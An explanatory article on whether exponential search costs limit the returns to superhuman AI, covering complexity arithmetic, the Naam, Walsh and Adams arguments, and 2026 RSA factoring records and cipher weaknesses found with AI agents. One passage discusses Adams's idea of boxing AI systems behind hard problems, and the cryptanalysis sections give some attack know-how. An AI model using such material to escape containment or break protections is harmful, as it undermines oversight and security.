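# Diminishing returns to intelligence from exponential search costs

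## What exponential cost means for a solver with more computing power

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a large increase in computing power lets a solver handle only slightly larger ones. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that if most problems worth solving are like this, a machine far more powerful than any person or organisation would still solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would achieve little more. Critics reply that these writers assume the least efficient way of searching, and that a small lead can be very valuable. Both sides draw on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size.

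### What a doubling adds

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes the problem 3-SAT as a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on, or switch 9 is on". The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Computer scientists call the switches variables and the rules clauses. The paper's smallest example has three switches and two rules. Under the first rule, at least one of switches 1 and 2 must be on, and under the second, at least one of switches 2 and 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules, namely the four with switch 2 on and the one with switch 2 off and the other two on.

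The obvious method is brute-force search, which tries candidate solutions one by one without using any structure in the problem. For three switches that takes seconds. But every extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 20 switches have about a million settings and 100 switches have about 10^30, more than any computer could try.

Let T(n) be the number of steps needed for a problem of size n. For brute-force search on the switches, T(n) is roughly c·2^n, where c is the work of checking one setting. More generally, a cost is exponential if it has the form

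T(n) = c·b^n

with b greater than 1, so that each added unit of size multiplies the work by b. Now give the solver a budget of B steps. Its solvable size, the largest instance it can finish, is the n at which c·b^n uses up the budget:

n = log_b(B/c).

Doubling the budget B raises the largest solvable size from log_b(B/c) to log_b(2B/c), which equals log_b(B/c) + log_b(2). The gain, log_b(2) or 1/log2(b), does not depend on B, so going from one laptop to two adds as much solvable size as going from one data centre to two.

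For b = 2, doubling the computing power lets a solver handle one more switch, so a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, adds about 20. In a table from the University of Maryland, a computer that takes a billion steps a second and faces a cost of 2^n reaches size 30 in a second, 42 in an hour and 55 in a year. With a cost of n², the same computer reaches 32,000 in a second and 180 million in a year. The constant c hardly matters. A companion table shows that dividing the 2^n cost by 100, as very careful programming might, raises the sizes only to 37 for a second and 61 for a year.

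A larger b is harsher. In chess a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. That number is the branching factor, the number of choices at each step of a search. A program that followed every line of play would need 35 times the work to look one move further, so a doubling of its budget would add about 0.2 of a move. (Real chess programs skip most lines, and their effective branching factor, the factor by which the work actually grows, is much smaller.)

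When the cost is a polynomial n^k, such as n² or n³, doubling the budget instead multiplies the solvable size by 2^(1/k). Subexponential costs grow more slowly than every exponential but may still outgrow every polynomial. If the cost is 2^√n, for example, the solvable size is the square of the number of doublings in the budget. That size is 900 for a budget of 2^30 steps, 961 for 2^31 and 1,024 for 2^32, so each doubling adds more than the one before.

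| Cost | Budget × 2 | Budget × 1,000 | Budget × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | size × 1.41 | size × 32 | size × 1,000 |
| n³ | size × 1.26 | size × 10 | size × 100 |
| 2^√n, starting from size 900 | 961 | about 1,600 | about 2,500 |
| 2^n | size + 1 | size + 10 | size + 20 |
| 3^n | size + 0.6 | size + 6.3 | size + 12.6 |
| 35^n | size + 0.2 | size + 1.9 | size + 3.9 |

The figures for a thousandfold speedup with n³, 2^n and 3^n methods go back to Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on hard problems. The University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity* reprints them, along with running times for fixed problem sizes. At a microsecond per step, a 2^n method needs 12.7 days for size 40 and 366 centuries for size 60.

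According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI posted a preprint with a subexponential method, which would refute the conjecture if the proof is correct. The proof was still under independent review when Dias and Lima wrote about it.

### What a better method changes

A solver can handle larger problems with a better algorithm as well as with more computing power, as the travelling salesman problem shows. A salesman must visit each of n cities once and return home, and wants the shortest round trip. Four cities allow only three different round trips, few enough to measure them all. Ten cities allow 181,440, and twenty about 6 × 10^16. Brute-force search is worse than exponential for this problem, since each new city multiplies the work by a larger factor than the last.

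Karl Menger asked in the 1930s whether anything could beat trying all the round trips through n cities, which takes on the order of n! steps. In the 1960s, Bellman and, independently, Held and Karp found a method that takes about 2^n·n² steps (Nederlof, 2026, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*). Once the salesman has visited some set of cities and stands in one of them, the order of the earlier visits makes no difference to the rest of the trip. So the method stores only the shortest route for each combination of visited set and current city, and discards the longer ones. The memory it needs also grows like 2^n (Fomin and Kaski, 2013, *Exact Exponential Algorithms*).

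Suppose a computer runs for an hour at a billion steps a second. Ignoring constant factors, it can solve problems with up to 15 cities by brute-force search and up to 31 by the 1960s method. A computer a thousand times faster can solve problems with up to 17 cities by brute-force search in the same time.

If the cost of solving a problem of size n is c·b^n, the largest size solvable with a computing budget B is log(B/c)/log(b). A method that lowers the base from b to b' therefore multiplies the solvable size by log(b)/log(b'). *A Measure & Conquer Approach for the Analysis of Exact Algorithms* gives this as a reason to study such methods: going from 2^n to 2^(0.9n) multiplies the solvable size by a constant factor, while a faster computer adds only a small amount. The factor in this example is about 1.11. For a solver that could already handle size 50, that adds between five and six units,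 as much as a computer 47 times faster would. At size 200 the gain is 22 units, which would otherwise require a computer almost five million times faster.

How does a method lower b? Imagine a party at which some guests quarrel with one another, and look for the largest group that contains no quarrelling pair. (This is the maximum independent set problem.) Brute-force search tries all 2^n groups. A better method picks a guest who quarrels with at least two others and considers two cases. If this guest stays away, n − 1 guests remain to decide about. If this guest comes, the two or more enemies must stay away, and at most n − 3 remain. The method repeats the step until nobody quarrels with more than one other person, at which point the rest is easy. The work for n guests is then at most the work for n − 1 plus the work for n − 3, and the growth factor x solves

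1 = 1/x + 1/x³,

which gives x ≈ 1.47. That multiplies the solvable size by 1.8 compared with brute-force search. The saving comes from pruning, that is, from skipping parts of the search that cannot change the answer: here, every group that includes the chosen guest and one of the enemies. Fomin and colleagues use equations of this kind for much more elaborate methods.

But better methods also have diminishing returns. Shang (2017), in *Exact Algorithms With Worst-case Guarantee For Scheduling*, traces the base for the independent set problem from 1.26 in 1977 to 1.1996 in 2017. By the rule above, the 1977 method tripled the solvable size compared with brute-force search, and the next forty years of work increased it by roughly another quarter. For the travelling salesman problem, Nederlof still counts the 1960s method as essentially the fastest with a worst-case guarantee. *Learning Augmented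 Exact Exponential Algorithms* (2026) describes cutting the base from 2 to 1.9 as a major achievement that takes fundamentally new ideas. By the same rule, that cut enlarges the solvable size by 8 percent. Kurt Gödel asked in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann how far, in general, the number of steps can fall below exhaustive search, and the answer still differs from one problem to the next.

### Hard problems, hard instances and good answers

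A huge number of candidate solutions does not by itself make a problem hard. Mertens (2002), in *Computational Complexity for Physicists*, gives the example of a firm that wants to link its offices by the cheapest set of phone lines. For 100 offices, there are more possible networks than atoms in the observable universe. Yet a simple rule finds the best one. It starts at any office and repeatedly adds the cheapest line that joins a new office to those already linked. Its running time is polynomial in the number of offices, and Mertens could solve cases with thousands of offices in seconds on a 2002 personal computer.

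Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the travelling salesman problem or for 3-SAT. Both are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. 3-SAT is one of those problems, since checking a setting of 100 switches only requires reading down the list of rules. A polynomial-time method for either 3-SAT or the travelling salesman problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

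NP-hardness describes the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. Most published running times do too. Mertens, for example, defines T(n) as the maximum running time over all instances of size n. Other instances of the same size can be much easier. If every rule in a puzzle with 100 switches contains "switch 1 is on", turning on that switch solves it, while another puzzle with 100 switches may keep a computer busy for years. Mertens adds that problems in the hard class are typically easy to solve, and that researchers have to tune their test instances carefully to get difficult ones. Digulescu's *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* cites programs that solve satisfiability instances with up to millions of variables. According to lecture notes from MIT, these programs still take exponential time on some instances, including some from practice.

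A published base may overstate even the worst-case cost, because it is usually only an upper limit that somebody has managed to prove. Fomin and colleagues showed this with the minimum dominating set problem, which is like placing as few fire stations as possible so that every town has one or borders a town that does. The fastest known method had a proven limit of about 2^(0.850n) steps. By measuring the method's progress differently, they proved that it never needs more than about 2^(0.598n). This raised the problem size guaranteed to be solvable in a given time by 42 percent, with no change to the program or the computer.

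The difficulty also depends on how good the answer has to be. An exact solution is the best possible one, while an approximate solution may fall short of it. If the shortest round trip is 1,000 kilometres and a quick method returns one of 1,010, the method has failed at the exact problem, but its answer is only 1 percent off, which would probably be good enough for a delivery firm. Mertens notes that good round trips are not very hard to find, even for large numbers of cities, and that the difficulty is in finding the best one. For the quarrelling guests, however, Fomin and colleagues point to a proof that even rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case.

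### Two meanings of "more intelligent"

A more intelligent solver could have a larger B or a smaller b. A larger B adds to the solvable size while a smaller b multiplies it, but the argument from exponential cost tends to treat the two as the same. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh writes that even exponential growth in "performance", meaning computing power, cannot keep up with the steepest costs. He concedes that much of AI uses heuristics, rules of thumb that often succeed on problems that are very hard in the worst case, but answers that the quality of heuristics has limits too.

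The writer Ramez Naam's version of the argument equates doubling intelligence with running twice as many steps of the same method. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the argument, quotes Naam as supposing that designing a mind is a problem with cost n². By his reckoning, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This is because, at cost n², doubling the budget multiplies the solvable size by 1.41, which is about 70 percent of 2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay also quotes, attributes a superior machine's advantage to having better imperfect heuristics than people have.

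The two kinds of gain are not independent, since a solver can spend computing power on looking for a better method. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* examines one form of this, using machine-learned predictions about the solution to try to speed up an exact search whose cost is exponential. Looking for a better method can be worthwhile even if it uses much of the available computing power. A solver with 2^50 steps, c = 1 and a method with b = 2 can solve problems up to size 50. If it spent half of its steps on finding a method with b = 1.9, it could reach size 52 with the other half, and size 53 on the next problem, when it would have the new method from the start. The formula treats b as given, so it can't show whether half the steps would be enough to find such a method.

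## The argument that exponential costs limit superhuman intelligence

### Naam, Walsh and Adams

The novelist Ramez Naam made the argument in two blog posts early in 2014. He was arguing against the "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a better one still, until within days or minutes the result is far beyond human understanding. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* he objects that most real-world problems do not scale linearly, so twice the effort does not solve a problem of twice the size. His main example is modeling molecules. An exact model requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons behave, and beyond a few electrons the calculation is so long that nobody attempts it. Chemists use approximations instead. Even for the fastest ones, which are also the least accurate, computing time grows with the square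 of the size of the system. Computers now do trillions of times more work per dollar than when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but Naam observes that the subject is still hard.

His second post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, goes further and calls many real-world problems exponentially difficult. Naam names exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem, the modelling of quantum systems and some cases of protein folding. He thinks that making a mind more intelligent may well belong on the list, and he models how slowly machines would then improve themselves, as the computer scientist Ed Felten also did on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. (Naam has since updated the first post. At cost n², the AI that is twice as intelligent as its makers now designs a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself, where the original had one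 only 70 percent as intelligent.)

The two posts treat very different rates of growth in computation as if they were alike. With Naam's figure of a trillion times more computing power, a chemist could handle a system a million times larger if the computation needed grows as n², where n is the system's size, but only 40 units larger if it grows as 2^n. A millionfold increase is a large return, so the argument works only if the growth is exponential or close to it, not just faster than linear.

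Naam also points to companies such as Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. Yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. That counts against an intelligence explosion, but growth with a constant doubling time is still exponential, and over a few decades it changed the world considerably.

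Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* argues against a similar claim. Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and disputed only that their intelligence would then run away exponentially. The last of his six arguments is about computational complexity. If computing power doubles every two years, a solver that needs 2^n steps for a problem of size n can handle problems one unit larger every two years. Brute-force search on the travelling salesman problem takes 20 times as much work for 21 cities as for 20, so adding that city requires nearly nine years of growth in computing power, and the wait for each further city gets longer. Some problems are beyond any computer, however fast, such as determining in general whether a given program will ever stop.

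Walsh replies to the objection about heuristics that they have limits, and that some classes of problems will defeat even a superhuman intelligence that wants only a rough answer. He names no such class, but theorems described in Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017) suggest some candidates. They show that for many problems in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a reasonable factor of the best one unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time. These theorems support Walsh on approximate answers, but they are about the worst case, so they leave open how well heuristics do on the instances that people meet in practice.

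The most recent version of the argument is also the most sweeping. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that nobody has a definition of intelligence from which one could prove anything about what an intelligent machine can do. Computer scientists do have a definition of hardness. It applies regardless of the details of the machine and covers every method anyone could invent, so a hard problem is hard for any mind. Designers of ciphers already rely on this, since an attacker without the key has to solve a hard problem to read a message. Adams, who was involved in starting the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, proposes using hard problems in the same way to build barriers around AI systems. Even if nobody does so, he expects hard problems to arise often enough in ordinary life to limit AIs, as they limit people.

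Adams admits that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, although he says all serious students of the question believe it. But even if it is true, his boxes may not confine anyone, because an NP-hard problem may have mostly easy instances. Cryptographers make the stronger assumption that a randomly chosen key is hard to find, and they design their ciphers to make it true. No one designs timetabling or packing problems to be hard to solve. According to Digulescu, nobody even knows how to construct a satisfiability puzzle that is hard for every heuristic.

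Adams does not say which everyday problems would limit a superhuman intelligence. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* lists some candidates: finding a meeting time for a dozen busy people, seating wedding guests, planning a round of errands, and choosing what to pack under an airline's weight limit. With n items to choose from, there are 2^n ways to pack the suitcase. The post adds that language models give better answers when they think for longer, but each further improvement requires multiplying the computing power again, which users soon cannot afford. A reader replied that nobody packs that way. People fill the suitcase, and when it is full they leave something behind or buy a bigger one. The blogger came to agree with most of the objections to the argument, concluding only that complexity is a "soft limit" in some circumstances.

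### The argument in numbered premises

Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets the argument out in steps in order to attack it. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. If so, the best agent will solve only slightly larger sizes than the others.
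4. An agent gains only a slightly greater reward from solving a slightly larger problem.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

It follows that one superhuman AI would make little difference in the long run. The argument then adds that if the consequences of each AI are small, the consequences of all of them together are small too. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but calls all five premises questionable or false.

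Complexity theory is relevant to the first three premises but does not fully support any of them. The travelling salesman problem has been proved NP-hard, but the argument also needs the empirical claim that the tasks that matter resemble the hardest instances of such problems and require exact answers. A delivery firm needs a route through today's 100 addresses, not a method that would work quickly for any 100 points an adversary might choose.

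The second premise depends on P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in December 2026. A proof would rule out polynomial running times but not a subexponential one such as 2^√n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would rule out such running times for 3-SAT, but it is a further conjecture, and OpenAI's preprint of October 2026 offers a refutation of it.

The third premise follows arithmetically if the cost has the form c·b^n and every solver has the same b. A solver with k times the computing power can then handle problems log_b(k) units larger. For b = 2, a millionfold advantage adds about 20 units, which is a lot for a solver stuck at size 15 and very little for one at size 5,000. For b = 1.01, it adds nearly 1,400. Whether a person, a company and a superhuman machine have the same b is an empirical question.

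The fourth and fifth premises are entirely empirical. Complexity theory cannot settle them because it measures the number of steps a computation takes, not the value of its answer. A route planner that handles 22 stops when its rival handles 20 might earn its owner a little more, or it might win the whole contract.

Extending the argument from one AI to all AIs also requires an empirical claim, which the writer William Hertling disputed in his reply to Naam in February 2014. Hertling agrees that rising difficulty makes a hard takeoff unlikely, but he considers a case where the first AI as capable as a person needs 10,000 computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that AI will need about 100 computers ten years later and only one ten years after that. Its owners could then run 10,000 copies on the number of computers that one copy used to need, without any copy solving a larger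 problem than before. Hertling compares this to chess, where very strong human players number perhaps in the hundreds or low thousands, while millions of computers can run the best programs.

### Ways round a hard problem

Branwen answers the first premise with seven ways around a worst-case result, listed roughly from least to most important in practice. First, a problem may be easier than people thought, because a proof does not apply (it may assume an ordinary computer when someone has a quantum one) or because a conjecture is false. A solver can also leave some steps to chance and accept an occasional wrong answer. If a method finds an existing solution in only half of its runs, the probability that fifty runs all miss it is about 1 in 10^15. But chance may add little on its own. Aaronson cites a conjecture that any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time using chance can also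 be solved in polynomial time without it.

A solver can also settle for doing well on typical instances, as the satisfiability programs in computer security do. It can specialise as well. Sorting n things by comparing them takes on the order of n·log(n) comparisons, but a teacher sorting exam papers by mark can put each paper on the pile for its mark without comparing any two. Sorting is already fast, so this example illustrates the method but is little evidence of how much it can reduce an exponential running time. A solver can also accept an approximate answer, as Naam's chemists do. For some problems, theorems on approximation limit how much this helps. For others, nearly all the work goes into the last fraction of a percent, which an approximate answer can leave out.

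The remaining two ways leave the hard problem as hard as it was. One is to change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner paints white lines or sticks barcodes on the floor, and the robot can always determine its location. The other is to work on problems that people cannot or will not attempt, such as guessing from the pixels of millions of photographs where each was taken. Whether either helps depends on the solver's goal. Someone who wants to read a particular encrypted message can sometimes steal the key instead of breaking the encryption, but a mathematician who wants to prove a particular theorem has less freedom to change the problem.

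Branwen answers the third premise partly by pointing out that hardware can get faster, programs can be written better, and an intelligent agent can acquire more computers. These replies are much weaker if the computation required really does grow exponentially. If it grows as 2^n, going from an input of size 50 to one of size 100 takes 2^50 times the computing power, or about a million billion times as much. Specialised chips and careful programming may give a factor of a thousand, which adds 10 to the input size. Branwen suggests that such gains could double the input size or multiply it by ten. They could if the computation grew as n², because ten times the size would then take only a hundred times the computing power.

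### Limits that apply to people too

If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to every ordinary computer and plausibly to human brains as well. Aaronson concludes that P ≠ NP does not imply any difference between people and machines. He writes that to defeat humanity, robots would only have to be smarter than people, with imperfect heuristics that beat the imperfect ones a billion years of evolution gave us. They would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

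In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson answers a blog reader who asked how people manage to do mathematics if it is computationally so hard. He says that human mathematics is extremely hit-or-miss, that mathematicians have useful heuristics from evolution and from a few thousand years of accumulated ideas, and that they normally don't care about arbitrary questions. A person who does well at a hard problem has therefore found, or chosen, an instance on which the heuristics work, while the general case still takes exponential time. A machine could do the same with better heuristics.

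However, Aaronson does not think that heuristics always work, and cryptographers try to design problems on which they fail. He also suspects that experience makes heuristics look more successful than they are, because people don't attempt plainly hopeless searches and so don't count them as failures. His examples of such searches include looking for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia and checking every formal proof of up to a billion lines for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

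Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh point by point. He grants that undecidable problems will remain undecidable, but argues that a machine does not have to solve them to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This answers the objection about undecidable problems but mostly doesn't address exponential ones, which can be solvable in principle and still take longer than the age of the universe to solve. For those, Yampolskiy points to other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers. However, Aaronson mentions a stronger form of the P ≠ NP conjecture, under which some NP problems are hard for quantum computers too.

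Yampolskiy had earlier come close to Walsh's view, writing that if P ≠ NP, some classes of problems would only ever have approximate solutions, and that any improvement in those solutions would come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The second claim does not follow. P ≠ NP rules out a polynomial-time method for the exact problem, but a cleverer solver could still find a smaller b or a better approximation, and researchers have found both many times without new hardware.

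In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define an artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They grant that it would be limited by complexity theory, the speed of light and the time that physical experiments take, but they call negative results of this kind "somewhat vacuous in practice". For instance, a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because that would take an exhaustive search of a vast tree of possible games. It could still play very strong chess with far less computation.

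Genewein and colleagues write that ruling out a capability that matters in practice would require theorems about problems that are hard and also have no good approximations, and that theorists know much less about such problems. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an efficient approximation can be may be to find one and run it. The known limits therefore give little reason to assume either that a superintelligence could cure ageing, one of their examples, or that it couldn't.

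The DeepMind researchers come close to agreeing with Naam and Walsh on one point. They write that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain beyond toy examples. Breakthroughs come from more efficient search, which relies on better starting assumptions, heuristics and quick estimates of how promising a plan is. A machine that differed from a person only in speed would run into the limit that the argument describes, so the dispute is about machines that also search better.

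### Four questions about each problem

How much a superhuman solver would gain varies by problem, and depends first on how fast the required computation grows with the problem's size. Knowing that a problem is NP-hard does not settle this, because the term concerns exact answers in the worst case. In Naam's chemistry example, the equation for a molecule's exact behaviour is intractable, but the computation needed for the crudest approximation grows only as n².

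A better algorithm might reduce the computation a search needs, as might structure in the instances that people meet, a tolerance for small errors, or a change to the surroundings like the lines on the warehouse floor. For some problems, including breaking a good cipher, there may be no known way to reduce it by much. The only option left is then more computing power, and each doubling adds the same small amount to the size of problem that can be solved.

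The third premise compares the best solver with the next best, but people may be far behind both. Suppose that solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, which limits the largest computers to size 60. If people can reach size 58 by their own methods, a machine can do only slightly better. If they can reach only size 15, the machine can solve problems four times as large, even though it has little advantage over a slightly smaller machine.

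A heuristic's running time leaves out the work of acquiring it. A heuristic that gives an answer in a second may have taken years to acquire, and human heuristics are the product of evolution. Genewein and colleagues note that a large trained model can store solutions that were computed once, so that later searches start from a better place, but training the model still takes computation and data. Naam's chemists give up accuracy for their shortcuts. If a million copies of a solver use a shortcut that was found once, each copy's share of the work is tiny. But if every new problem needs its own shortcut, and the work of finding one grows as fast as the search would have, the total work still grows exponentially.

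## Breaking cryptographic keys

Ciphers fit the argument from exponential cost better than any other problem, which is why Adams uses them as his model for limits on AI. Designers try to make a cipher that takes almost no work to use with the key and that an attacker without the key can attack no better than by search. They don't always succeed, and in 2026 AI systems found several cases where they had failed.

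### Guessing a symmetric key

In a symmetric cipher, the sender and recipient use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose shortest keys are 128 bits (binary digits) long. An attacker who knows how the original message begins can try keys one at a time until one produces that beginning. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces output as garbled as a key with every bit wrong, so the attacker can't tell whether a guess was close. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and each additional bit doubles the number.

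Suppose a machine tests a trillion keys a second. In a year it can try every 64-bit key. A machine a trillion times faster can try every 104-bit key in a year, but would need almost 11 million years to try every 128-bit key, and on average half that time to find the right one. A trillion is about 2^40, so the faster machine can search keys 40 bits longer in the same time. If computing power doubles every two years, that improvement takes 80 years.

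Lengthening a key adds far less work for the defender than for the attacker. AES uses 14 rounds of scrambling with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the longer key requires about 40 percent more work from the user but gives the attacker 2^128 times as many keys to search.

All this assumes that the cipher has no shortcut, which a long key doesn't guarantee. Suppose someone encrypts each message twice, with two separate 56-bit keys, hoping for the strength of a 112-bit key. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can encrypt the message with every possible first key, decrypt the encrypted form with every possible second key, and look for a match. That takes a lot of memory but only about 2^57 steps, instead of 2^112. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut. Cryptographers trust it because many of them have tried to find one and failed.

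### Factoring large numbers

RSA, a cipher from 1977, lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret. A user multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product N. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but decrypting it requires a private key, which is easy to compute from p and q. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) gives the computation in two lines. An attacker who can factor N can therefore compute the key.

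Guessing primes is hopeless. A 260-digit N with two prime factors of 130 digits each leaves about 3 × 10^127 candidates. But N has structure that a random AES key lacks, and a small case shows how to use it. To factor 1,649, square some numbers slightly above its square root and subtract 1,649:

41² − 1,649 = 32, and 43² − 1,649 = 200.

Subtracting 1,649 from 41² and 43² leaves 32 and 200. Neither is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 leaves the remainder 114, 1,649 must divide 114² − 80², which is 34 × 194. The largest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97. The number 42 doesn't help here because 42² − 1,649 = 115 has a single factor of 23, and neither 32 nor 200 has another to make the product a square.

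Large factorizations have the same two stages. Computers first collect a great many remainders that split into small primes, which is called sieving, and then solve a huge system of equations to find a combination that makes a square. The number field sieve, the fastest published method for large N on ordinary computers, uses a second number system to keep the remainders small, because small numbers split more often. Its cost is roughly

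L(N) = exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The full formula has a further term that fades as N grows. Without it, the formula is better for comparing two sizes than for predicting the cost of either.

The length of N in bits is proportional to ln N. Because the formula raises ln N to the power of 1/3, the computation required grows subexponentially with the length, and each doubling of computing power adds more bits to the length that can be broken than the last doubling did. The growth would be exponential if the power were 1 and the formula had no ln ln N term.

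| Length of N | Work compared with 829 bits | Bits gained per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | |
| 862 bits | 2.6 | 24 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 | 25 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 | 26 |
| 2,048 bits | 2.3 × 10^11 | 34 |

Factoring an 896-bit RSA key takes about 7 times more work than factoring an 829-bit one, so the work doubles roughly every 24 bits. A 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times more work again. A trillionfold increase in computing power, which adds 40 bits to the longest AES key that can be searched, would move the factoring record from 896 bits to about 2,250. That is longer than 2,048 bits, which UC San Diego gives as the shortest RSA key in good practice.

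RSA keys are much longer than AES keys because their users have already allowed for attacks faster than trying every key. Cook's *New RSA number factored* equates an 862-bit RSA key with a 74-bit symmetric key. On the same scale, a 1,024-bit RSA key is equivalent to a symmetric key of about 80 bits, and a 2,048-bit RSA key to one of about 110 bits.

### The records of 2026

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of products of two primes and offered prizes for factoring them. Cryptographers still use the list to decide how long keys should be. Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-250 has 250 digits (829 bits) while RSA-896 has 896 bits. *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2021) describes the number field sieve computation that factored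 RSA-240, a 795-bit number, in December 2019. The same team factored RSA-250 two months later. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020), this took about 2,700 core-years, the work of 2,700 processor cores for a year, spread over tens of thousands of machines. Sieving accounted for nine-tenths of the computation.

The record then stood for six and a half years. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits, on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Lu joked that the method was "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported at first that Lu had apparently used no AI. Later accounts contradict this. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credits AI agents and GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. The agent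 was Devin, a Cognition product.

Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that in both cases the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the computation ran on otherwise idle machines. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such records, also lists RSA-270, an 895-bit number, among the year's factorizations, and classes all three as faster engineering rather than advances in mathematics. The method was still the number field sieve, so L(N) still applied.

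No public figures separate the contributions of the chips, the agents' programming and the idle time, but a rough calculation is possible. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, close to the 2.6 in the table. On the 2020 processors, RSA-260 would therefore have taken about 7,000 core-years and RSA-896 about 18,000. By one estimate, a record run in 2026 took 4,900 GPU-days, or about 13 GPU-years, worth some $400,000 at market prices. Each GPU therefore did the work of between 500 and 1,300 of the older cores. That factor includes both the faster chip and the programming that made the sieve run well on it. Using idle machines saved the researchers most of the cost but didn't reduce the amount of computation.

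This is what we would expect if costs grow exponentially. A gain of several hundredfold per chip raised the record by 67 bits, or 8 percent, though the researchers also used far fewer chips than the 2020 team. But the value of those bits depends on which keys people still use. According to Ivezic, Weis thinks many organisations with data-centre GPUs could break 1,024-bit keys. The estimate of 4,900 GPU-days makes that plausible. Scaling it up with the formula suggests that a 1,024-bit key would occupy 10,000 GPUs for two to six weeks, if the work divides evenly. A 2,048-bit key would still need about a billion times as much computation.

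AI agents have also reduced the work an attack requires. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them that take less work. Keys of 2,048 bits and longer remain secure. A forger does not always need the key, so the second result partly comes from solving a different problem. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes another attack from September that would let a state's computers break RSA when the system omits the padding that normally protects each message. Ferreira does not consider it very practical yet.

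### Structure that AI found in ciphers

Unlike the factoring records, which came from doing a known calculation faster, two results from July 2026 came from noticing properties of the schemes being attacked. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, improved the known attacks on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES. Neither result affects any system in use.

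HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It is a candidate for the post-quantum standards, a set of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names the Leiden mathematician Léo Ducas as one of its designers. HAWK's security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The user keeps a convenient description of the grid secret and publishes a less convenient one, from which an attacker has to work out the secret one. The grid turned out to have a symmetry that no earlier attack had used. Symmetry can shorten a search, much as a repeating pattern on a floor saves someone from inspecting every tile.

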